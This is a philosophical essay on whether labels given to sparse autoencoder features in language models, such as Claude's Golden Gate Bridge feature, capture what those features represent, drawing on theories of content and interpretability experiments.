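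Fine-tuning also probably didn't select this particular feature, which is one of millions, because few ratings can have depended on facts about the Golden Gate Bridge. But on Millikan's theory, a mechanism with a general function can give functions to the particular states it produces. For example, a chameleon's skin can match a background that no chameleon has met before, and the new pattern still has the function of matching it. If fine-tuning gave Claude a general mechanism for answering questions truthfully, whatever their subject, the bridge feature could get its function from that mechanism. Steering one feature doesn't show whether Claude has such a mechanism.

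Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone might be enough in formally constrained domains such as board games. A model like Othello-GPT may keep track of the board because this helps it predict legal moves. But in Othello the list of moves determines the position, so the text and the board always match, unlike the text and the world in the Kraków case. The bridge could change colour without the text changing, so success with Othello only weakly supports the same conclusion about the bridge.

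Photographs don't settle what the feature is about either. A photograph has a more direct causal connection to the bridge than a paragraph by someone who has never been there, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model that processes images still needs the right training history to represent more than patterns of pixels. They imagine recording everything that millions of people see, hear and do, and training a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network would have far richer data than Claude, but its task would still be to predict recordings.

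Their summary also raises the possibility that models have content that doesn't match human concepts, because the models' training differs so much from human learning. If so, all four candidates for the bridge feature might be wrong.

### Whether "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is an error

Golden Gate Claude's statement that it was the bridge is false. That doesn't settle whether the feature also misrepresented something, but on a teleosemantic account it plausibly did, because training favoured a direction that is strongly active when the context concerns the bridge, and steering made it strongly active in conversations about other things. A V1 neuron misrepresents the scene in the same way if a surgeon's electrode makes it fire when there is no edge.

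However, this error doesn't help to choose a label. Before the steering took effect, such a conversation didn't mention the bridge, by name or otherwise, or any other landmark, so the feature's activity was wrong under all four candidate labels. One could also deny that it was an error, since training gave the feature no function at ten times its maximum strength.

Mistakes that the model makes without interference would be more useful. An experimenter could give Claude a passage about a restaurant called the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activity would be correct if the feature is about the name and an error if it is about the bridge. Switching the feature off would then show whether its activity helped Claude predict the passage or led it to expect fog and tolls. Such tests could rule out the name, as the Alcatraz test could rule out landmarks, but they couldn't separate the bridge from text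 about the bridge, because they judge predictions against text. Experimenters would need cases like Williams's for that, in which the text and the world disagree and the training rewarded agreement with the world.

### Swampman

In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" walks and talks like an ordinary person, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped its states. Theories that rely on history, such as classical teleosemantics, therefore have the odd consequence that those states are about nothing. Landau and Keren describe Shea's reply, which accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but holds that they gain it as Swampman deals with its surroundings and learns from feedback.

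A random number generator could in principle produce Claude's weights by chance, and the resulting model would be a Swampman. Claude itself isn't one, because training produced its weights, and neither is a copy on another server, because it was made from the trained original. In the accidental model, the bridge feature would be active on the same passages, and steering it would produce the same love story. A teleosemanticist must say that this feature is about nothing. Shea's reply would help only if the accidental model started to learn from feedback, which usually means further training, since a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

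If teleosemantics is correct, activation and steering results can't establish step 4 without evidence about training. Someone who finds it absurd that two identical models could differ in content has a reason to reject teleosemantics, or at least to look for another account.

### Reference inherited from writers

People can refer to Aristotle although nobody alive has met him. Saul Kripke explained this by a chain of use that starts when someone names a thing and continues as other people pick up the name from earlier speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that the words in a language model's input have this kind of history, so a model can use them to refer without having perceived anything. Koch (2025) argues that names in a model's output can inherit their reference from the training data.

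Kripke's account is difficult to apply to language models because it requires each speaker to intend to refer to the same thing as the people from whom they learned the name. Grindrod avoids attributing such intentions to models by adapting an account by Gareth Evans. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can recognise the named thing and add information about it, from its consumers, who only draw on that information. Almost everyone is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod counts language models as consumers too, because they have stored the information that goes with a name and can use it. Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, partly to settle which of several people or things a shared name refers to. Grindrod suggests that what is said later in a conversation might settle this instead.

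The best objection to using this account here is that the bridge feature isn't a word that speakers passed on to one another. The model formed it during training. A defender can reply that nobody passes on brain states either. If the brain state a reader uses to process the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle, then the feature Claude uses to process the name "Golden Gate Bridge" could refer to the bridge.

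This reply is promising, but it assumes that the feature's function is to handle that name, which the count of passages didn't settle. It would also cover only some features. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that Koch's argument applies to proper names and a class of related expressions called paradigm terms, so it wouldn't obviously extend to a feature for errors in code.

Rhee tries to explain how inherited reference gets from words into a model's activations. Rhee holds that reference is a "referential profile", an organised set of ways to identify a thing, describe it, distinguish it from others and correct mistakes about it, rather than a single link between a word and an object. Human dealings with the world leave traces of these profiles in language. Training turns those traces into weights, which shape the model's activations and output. Any reference a model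 gets this way is derivative, because it comes from the people who wrote the text. But it doesn't come from the people who label features, so it would support a weaker version of step 5, in which the feature already has borrowed content before anyone names it.

The bridge feature is one of Rhee's main examples. Claude receives the name "Golden Gate Bridge" as a series of tokens, none of which stands for the bridge by itself. Yet the series activates a structure associated with the whole name and with San Francisco, tourism and the bridge's appearance. Rhee concludes that the feature is "a machine-internal handle on an entity-like profile" because amplifying it changes what Claude writes in many contexts. Rhee concedes that if the feature merely correlated with the phrase, it might reflect only a surface pattern.

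Steering is not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. It also worked on the "coff" feature that Ronge and colleagues found, which responded to a surface pattern. The range of things that Golden Gate Claude mentioned supports Rhee's view, although words that often occur together might also explain it. Rhee also points out that once a model has produced "Golden", it is very likely to produce "Gate" and then "Bridge", as one would expect if the feature were for the name.

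Profiles also have vague boundaries. The bridge's profile includes San Francisco and its other sights, so the theory doesn't determine whether a weak response to Alcatraz is part of the bridge's profile or a mistake about it.

### Maps and neighbours

A map represents a city partly because its lines are arranged like the streets. Some philosophers think that internal states can also represent the world through a structural correspondence, in which relations among the states match relations among things. Williams describes several such correspondences in language models. For example, Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours produced similar activations in models trained on text. The match with a standard map of colours was modest but statistically significant.

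But structural correspondences are easy to find. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids, because the match has nothing to do with the frog's success. A correspondence can support content only if the system exploits it, which means that the system's processing is sensitive to the relations among its internal states and its success depends on how well those relations match the world.

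There is some evidence of the required sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a language model answered questions about capitals partly by adding a list of numbers to its activations. When they took the list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". Often this only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Still, the result suggests the model can use a relation between activations as well as the activations themselves.

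It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world, because the activations might match patterns in text, which in turn match the world. Chen and colleagues (2023) found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Williams argues that because the models had been trained only to predict text, the experiment should have scored their answers on whether they were probable, not whether they were true. Williams also objects that the experiment didn't test whether the models relied on which words occur together.

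A better experiment would adjust the activations once towards the facts and once towards the statistics of text, and compare the effects on performance. This requires cases in which the facts and the statistics differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja".

The bridge feature's neighbours allow a rough version of this comparison, and they match patterns of association at least as well as they match a map. Alcatraz and the Presidio are closer to the feature than Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are, which fits the geography. The film *Vertigo* and the 1906 earthquake are also nearby, and although neither has a place on a street map, people often mention both when they write about San Francisco. A sharper test would compare an obscure building near the bridge with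 the Brooklyn Bridge, which is a continent away but often appears in the same articles as the Golden Gate Bridge.

This result fits conceptual-role theories, which hold that a concept's content comes from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use the example of a postage stamp. A stamp is defined by how it relates to payment, letters and delivery rather than by its physical properties, since it could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online. They argue that language models can learn many such relations from text, and that reference is only one, optional part of a concept's role. The bridge feature's content would then be its relations to concepts such as Alcatraz, the Presidio, fog and tolls.

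The main objection is that many different sets of things could have the same pattern of relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would make such a network of features fit our world rather than some other. A novelist could invent a city with a bridge, a prison island, a park, an earthquake and a film, related to one another in the same way as those in San Francisco. The same network would fit both cities equally well, and nothing inside it would make it about the real one. Adding more detail would help only if no other city, real or invented, could share that detail.

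Piantadosi and Hill can accept this for many concepts, because they don't think that every concept has to refer to something. They also think that having the right relations can help someone determine what a concept refers to. But a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is supposed to refer to one particular object. If the feature's content consists only of its relations to its neighbours, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is too specific. A more accurate label would describe a famous bridge with a certain set of associations, without specifying which bridge it is.

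## Features that respond to several things and features that split

Anyone who labels the bridge feature, whether as one bridge or as a type of famous bridge, assumes that there is a definite thing to label. But a feature might respond to things that have nothing in common, so that no single description fits it. It might also exist only because researchers trained an autoencoder of a particular size on a particular body of text, in which case another autoencoder trained on the same model might not contain it.

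### One unit, several subjects

Suppose a unit is active on the word "bank" in passages about lenders and also in passages about rivers. Its content could take at least three forms:

- Two contents: the unit is about lenders in some passages and riversides in others, as the word "bank" is.
- One disjunctive content: the unit is always about "a lender or a riverside", so it is right in both kinds of passage.
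- One content that nobody has a word for: the model groups lenders and riversides by something they share, but no human concept matches it.

New passages can help an investigator choose. If the unit responds to the word "bank", it should also be active on "a bank of switches", which the label "a lender or a riverside" doesn't predict. To tell whether the unit has two contents or one disjunctive content, the investigator has to look at the later layers. If the unit's activity affects them differently depending on whether the passage also mentions money or water, the unit works like an ambiguous word in context. If the effect is the same in both cases, the disjunctive description fits better. This test isn't decisive, because a feature for a single country also has different effects in different sentences. A disjunctive label is also always available, since anyone can join the things that activate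 a unit with "or", which is Fodor's disjunction problem again.

The unit might also have no content by itself. The letter "a" helps spell "cat" and "tax" but isn't about cats or taxes. According to the superposition hypothesis, many individual neurons also have no content by themselves.

### More directions than dimensions

A network with two neurons has only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three subjects, A, B and C, by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. When A alone is present at strength 1, the reading along A's direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. The network can therefore identify any of the three subjects when it appears alone, although each neuron responds to at least two of them and so looks polysemantic.

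The arrangement works less well when subjects occur together. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.3, the reading for A falls to 0.85. The reading for B is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which becomes zero, so the network fails to detect B. Because of this effect, which researchers call interference, superposition works better for subjects that rarely appear in the same passage.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that the overlap between two directions is a poor measure of how much they interfere. For two features *i* and *j* with directions of length 1, they define effective interference as

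$$I_{ij} = (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\;\text{mean}[\,a_i a_j\,]$$

The first factor is the overlap, which runs from −1 to 1. The second is the average product of the two features' activities over many tokens. If the features are never active together, this product is zero and the overlap does no harm. Overlap can also reflect a real relation, as in models whose directions for the days of the week form a circle. So the closeness of the bridge and Alcatraz features can't show whether the bridge feature's weak responses to other landmarks are interference or reflect a connection that Claude uses.

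### Features that do not distinguish a word's senses

A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank" rather than representing two concepts in superposition. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) studied 407 words with at least two senses, using sentences where human annotators had marked the sense. They compared neurons' activity on the same word in different senses with their activity on different words that shared a sense. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the activity more similar than sharing a meaning did. Some neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts may therefore just respond to a word.

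Autoencoders did not remove the problem. Ait Hou and Hwa call a feature sense-blind if it responds about equally to both senses of a word. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features for GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, between 18% and 32% of the features active on a typical word were sense-blind, depending on the layer. In a dictionary four times larger, the range was 22% to 33%, and the share was higher than in the smaller dictionary at four of the five layers they checked.

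These figures show that extra capacity doesn't automatically separate senses, but they don't measure how many features are polysemantic. For example, a feature for nouns should respond equally to both senses of "bank". That response would conflict with the feature's label only if the label mentioned lenders.

A striking example is feature 5132, which was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "dance". Its automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is clearly wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, but those 232 words don't share a form, and the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs. It might respond to something very general that no English phrase describes, or to no one thing at all, so it isn't clear that any label would be right.

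### Splitting, absorption and composition

Larger dictionaries divide a subject more finely. In their smallest dictionary, with about a million features, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two features in its place, and the largest had eleven. In this process, called feature splitting, the new features point in directions close to the original's but respond to more specific subjects. Some new features do not come from splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features close to the San Francisco features, and the smallest had nothing like them.

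Rare subjects often get no feature, as with some London boroughs. Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency with 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A subject had an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that means slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the team couldn't tell whether a subject's frequency in one or the other mattered.

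Absorption leaves a general feature with exceptions. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one was active on "she", "girl" and women's names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", because a new feature covered that name. The new feature's direction includes the information that Lily is a woman's name, so someone who labelled the general feature "women's names" and measured its sensitivity might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as one.

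In composition, the autoencoder replaces separate features with one for their combination because this lowers the penalty in the training loss. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for "red" and "circle", and its activations for a red circle contain one unit of each. A dictionary with separate features has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, multiplied by the penalty's weight. A single "red circle" feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same activations exactly with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is 29% smaller. For three colours and three shapes, the dictionary needs nine combined features instead of six separate ones, which a large dictionary has room for. Absorption reduces the penalty in a similar way, since only one feature has to be active on "Lily" instead of two.

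A composite feature can pass both tests in the argument from activation and steering. The "red circle" feature is active only on red circles, and steering it adds the directions for "red" and "circle", so the model will probably write about red circles. But the model may handle colour and shape separately and have no unit for the combination. The Golden Gate Bridge feature could likewise be a composite of directions for San Francisco, bridges and famous landmarks. Its label would still describe when the feature is active and what it does, but it would name a combination that the autoencoder had made into a single feature.

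### Dictionaries that disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary gives a unique and complete list of a model's basic units, ones that do not break down further. They studied eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for a Gemma model.

To test completeness, they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If a feature's direction was unlike any in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually made the rebuilt activations more accurate, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and the next smaller dictionary, with 768 features, had nothing close to it. If the direction was close to an existing one, adding it usually made the rebuilt activations less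 accurate, because both features then contributed the same information. They could avoid this by swapping whole groups of similar features.

To test whether features break down into parts, they then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 units. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

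The result shows that features' directions overlap in an orderly way, but it is weaker evidence that the features are composites. The meta-SAE's units accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The units listed for Einstein would also fit other German scientists, so what distinguishes him from them may lie in the rest. The wrong answers in the multiple-choice test were random features, so a rough description could be enough to pick the right one.

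In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model's activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction, each time maximizing overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

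Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One had a well-scoring label about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

The bridge feature comes from an older ReLU autoencoder, a type that gave more consistent features in tests. But consistency fell as dictionaries grew, and the bridge feature's dictionary is about 250 times larger than the Llama dictionaries. Nobody has reported whether training a second autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet would produce the same feature.

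The features an autoencoder learns also depend on how much text it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with versions trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the rebuilt activations preserved a model's predictions almost as well as the full version's did. But in one type of autoencoder for Gemma, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full version. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Very different sets of features can therefore rebuild activations about equally well.

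### Whether a label names a product of the method

These results suggest an argument against labels:

1. Which features a dictionary contains depends on its size, its training text and its random start.
2. The model stays the same whatever the researchers choose for these.
3. So the list of features is partly a product of the method.
4. So a label names a product of the method and does not report content that the model already had.

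If this argument works, step 5 of the argument from activation and steering fails even if labellers contribute nothing, because the autoencoder made the feature they labelled.

One reply is that maps at different scales can all be accurate. A road atlas shows San Francisco as a dot and a street map shows dozens of neighbourhoods, but the city exists whichever scale the publisher chooses. Similarly, one San Francisco feature and eleven narrower ones could both describe Claude accurately. The features a researcher finds can depend on the method even if they are all real, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

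This reply accounts well for splitting but poorly for absorption, in which a feature fails to fire on some cases its label covers because a more specific feature fires instead. Anyone who relied on that label alone would be misled. The reply also has trouble explaining why dictionaries of the same size, trained from different random starts, share only about 30% of their features. A model may contain so many real directions that each training run finds a different selection, in which case two dictionaries could differ without either being wrong.

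A less favourable explanation is that the dictionaries describe the same activations along different axes. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the features that vary with the random start contribute little to rebuilding activations or predicting text, and lie in groups of directions that do recur between runs. One can describe a position in a field by its distance north and east, or by its distance northeast and northwest. Both descriptions are correct, and neither pair of axes is a property of the field. If unstable features work this way, a group of them might carry content even though no single member matches anything distinct in the model. A label on one member would then be too precise.

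### Features that persist

The strongest reply questions how far the premise about size, text and random start holds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) start from the hypothesis that a model builds each activation from a few directions, called atoms, drawn from a very large fixed set. They prove that if these atoms exist and occur in enough different combinations, any smaller set of directions that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. They also prove that an autoencoder too small to include every atom should still find the most common ones, if researchers allow a suitable number of features to be active together.

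They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This person would have to add a word like "nosidewalk" to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once the two sometimes occur apart. For the same reason, composite features should split as dictionaries grow.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had a close match in each of five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't require sparsity. Some broad features, including one for words that begin with "a", disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. When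 the team let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, these features no longer disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

The theory also offers an account of polysemantic features. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. It was also active on a question about Autobots and Decepticons that didn't contain the letters these words share, so it wasn't responding only to spelling. Peng and colleagues approximated its direction as a sum of directions from their largest dictionary, including separate ones for the films and for electrical transformers. They call such a feature a molecule. If they are right, it is a bundle of items that need their own labels, so it needs neither a disjunctive label nor a new word.

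These results seriously weaken the argument against labels, but mostly for common features, which were the most likely to persist. At least 41% of features had no match across collections of text. The results may not apply to Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the bridge is a rare subject and Claude is a different kind of model.

Even if the atoms exist, there is a limit on what activating texts can reveal about their directions. Suppose Claude has atoms for San Francisco and for the bridge, with directions **s** and **b**, and the San Francisco atom is always active when the bridge atom is. Let *p* and *q* be their activities. Then for any positive number *t*,

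$$p\,\mathbf{s} + q\,\mathbf{b} = (p + tq)\,\mathbf{s} + q\,(\mathbf{b} - t\,\mathbf{s})$$

Both sides rebuild the same activations, and the two features are active on exactly the same texts in each, so Peng and colleagues treat the two sides as equivalent. The features would get the same labels on both sides, but steering with them would have different effects, because the bridge direction on the right contains less of the San Francisco direction. We can't tell which direction Claude uses from a label chosen by looking at activating texts.

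### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by changing the training. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains dictionaries within dictionaries. For Gemma, the first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a minor term, the loss adds up the errors:

$$\text{loss} = |\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_{2048}|^2 + |\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_{6144}|^2 + \dots + |\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_{65536}|^2$$

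Here each **r** is the list of activations rebuilt from that many features. An early feature for women's names must also activate on "Lily", because the smallest dictionary has to rebuild the activations without the later features.

The team measured the effect on features for the first letters of words. With 40 features active per token on average, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, against 0.49 for a comparable ordinary autoencoder. The nested dictionary needed one feature per letter, while the ordinary autoencoder spread the information over three. The nested dictionary's rebuilt activations accounted for slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%.

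So absorption is largely an effect of the training method, and a better method can reduce it. But this also confirms that the features a dictionary learns depend on its training loss. Bussmann and colleagues got broad features by building in a preference for them, so their nested dictionary is only weak evidence that Gemma itself organises subjects from broad to narrow. Nesting also doesn't fix the disagreement between dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

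### Parts of an activation and parts of a meaning

Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, the decoder would only show that a sum of features can rebuild the activations for a word. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, uses an analogy to argue that we can't infer from this that the features' meanings add up to the word's meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten strips, many strips would be identical, so the same strip could help to rebuild many different words. The similarity between those words would come from the font and layout and have nothing to do with what they mean.

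Grindrod accepts that features differ from strips in an important way, because people can often interpret features. A strip that helped to rebuild "king" would be no more likely to turn up in "queen" than in "kind". The analogy therefore shows that accurate reconstruction isn't evidence of meaning, but not that features lack meaning. The case for a label has to rest on the feature's activity and effects.

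Grindrod also finds that actual features don't look like the parts of a definition. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four features were noticeably active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One was for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and one for verbs involving the body. The feature for "grow" supplies nearly all of the word's meaning, so the others add facts about its grammar and context. A random sample of Gemma features included ones for roofs, sports injuries and video compression standards, which are too specific to be basic ingredients of other meanings. Nested dictionaries looked somewhat better, but even their most general group had a feature for error handling in one kind of software compilation.

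Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units comparable to words, which get their meaning from their relations to one another. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" can still be accurate if this is right, because a label doesn't have to name a basic unit, just as the word "table" is accurate even though tables have parts.

More generally, features may not be the basic units of a model's computation. Dennett argued that a system can know something without a separate internal item that stands for it. A chess player who always moves the knight correctly may have no inner statement of the rule, only a set of habits that together produce legal moves. Claude might know some London boroughs this way, in which case even a larger dictionary would not find features for them.

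Some real features may also correspond to nothing a reader could find in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times has to keep count, and the count has a precise role, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a language model has features like this, researchers who look only at the passages that activate them will call them uninterpretable or name them after whatever those passages happen to share.

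## How interpreters can read their own concepts into a model

Researchers may be projecting when they name a feature after whatever its activating passages happen to share. Projection means attributing a label's content to a feature based on evidence that would look the same if the feature lacked that content.

A projected label can still be true. A doctor who diagnoses flu in every patient each January will often be right, but the diagnosis is uninformative because every patient gets it. The label "misspellings in code" was false but not projected, because Templeton and colleagues checked it against passages that could refute it and found one that did.

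To see how strongly some evidence supports a label, we can compare two probabilities:

$$\text{support} = \frac{P(\text{evidence, if the feature has the content})}{P(\text{evidence, if it does not})}$$

Suppose a label scores 0.9 on some test. If 90% of features with the content the label describes reach that score, and 9% of features without it do, the score is good evidence for the label because features with the content are ten times as likely to reach it. If 90% of both groups reach it, the score doesn't help tell them apart, and anyone who relies on it alone is projecting.

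Researchers estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio with a control, applying the same procedure to something that lacks the content and measuring how often they get the same evidence. A ratio near 1 shows that the evidence is weak, but not that everyone who uses the label is projecting, because they may have other evidence for it.

A human concept can enter at six stages between the model and the published label:

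| Stage | How the concept can enter | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the text | Passages from one source share topics and style | Repeat with text from other sources |
| Assuming sparsity | The autoencoder can only find concepts arranged in certain ways | Try other designs, and artificial data with known features |
| Choosing examples | The strongest activations fit a label best | Sample all strengths, and write new matching text |
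| Wording the label | A broad phrase also fits examples of something narrower | Test the label on near misses |
| Scoring the label | The scoring model can recognise patterns that the network never learned | Score features from random networks and random dictionaries |
| Selecting showcases | Readers see only the most satisfying features | Sample at random, and allow for the number of features tested |

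### A neuron with three meanings

The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave the model sentences from several sources and looked at which ones activated each neuron most. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what songs mean when the sentences came from the website Quora, and to dated historical events when they came from Wikipedia. When they came from novels, the sentences that activated it most described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

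The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held top-activating sentences or randomly drawn ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences.

The annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, which shows that they were not seeing patterns everywhere. The top sentences along almost any direction really did resemble one another. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest along a direction tend to be alike. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region of the space, which explains why the pattern changes with the source. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

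Calling neuron 221 a "song meaning" neuron after reading the Quora examples would be a clear case of projection, because a random direction yields such evidence just as often.

Unlike neuron 221, the bridge feature responded to the same subject in different sources. Its published top examples came from the autoencoder's training text, but it also responded to Wikipedia sentences about the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. If this were an illusion like the one in BERT, the examples from each source would probably have suggested a different subject.

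### What an autoencoder can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every autoencoder design assumes something about how a model arranges its concepts, and finds the concepts that fit that assumption. In the design used for Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activations, plus an offset, is above zero, so all the activations that make it active lie on one side of a flat boundary. A feature can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

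Suppose a model's activations for "cold", "warm" and "hot" lie in that order along a straight line. A flat boundary can separate "cold" or "hot" from the other two, but not "warm". A researcher might then find features for "cold" and "hot" and conclude that the model doesn't represent "warm".

Another common design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the most active features on each token and sets the rest to zero. Because it ranks features against each other, it can separate some concepts that a flat boundary can't. But it allows the same number of active features for every input, whereas some concepts need more dimensions than others. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle, which takes two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all". In their tests on artificial data and real activations, the standard designs missed concepts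 that broke their assumptions. A new design, which allowed for concepts that a flat boundary can't separate and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions, found some of them.

This argument doesn't show that the labels on the features an autoencoder finds are false, because a method that finds only some kinds of feature can still find real ones. Interpreters project their own concepts onto the model if they infer from the autoencoder's list of separate directions that the model stores each concept as a separate direction, since the autoencoder would have returned such a list whatever the model did.

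An autoencoder can also return directions that don't match anything in its data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations, each made by adding together about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mostly ones that appeared often.

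Unlike real features, the artificial directions were active independently of one another. But the experiment directly measures how little a good reconstruction proves. It also suggests that features for rare subjects, such as a particular bridge, need more evidence than features for common ones.

### Labels from the strongest examples

The online critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest activations, and compares the practice to calling water "the drowning liquid". By Anthropic's own ratings, the text at the bridge feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimates from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations.

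A commenter replied, much as Templeton and colleagues had argued, that strong activations have more effect on the model. This is a good reason to keep the label, but it doesn't help someone who uses a feature as an alarm. A company that shut down a model whenever its "code error" feature was active would get many false alarms, and if it set a high threshold to avoid them, it would miss some real errors.

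Looking at activating examples can never reveal the cases in which a feature should have been active and wasn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to look for them:

1. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature, ten of them from its strongest activations.
2. They asked a language model to write ten new passages like these, without showing it a label.
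3. They counted how many of the new passages activated the feature.

They tried this on a dictionary of about a million features for the smaller Gemma 2 model. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9. Yet 82 of these were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

The new passages might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared some of them with the originals without knowing which kind they were seeing. The judges rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

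The labels for the 82 features are too broad. If one were labelled "harmful requests", an investigator would expect the feature to be active on harmful requests in general, but the examples behind the label would look the same if the feature covered only some harmful requests. The interpreter has therefore projected the label's breadth, even though the label describes the examples correctly.

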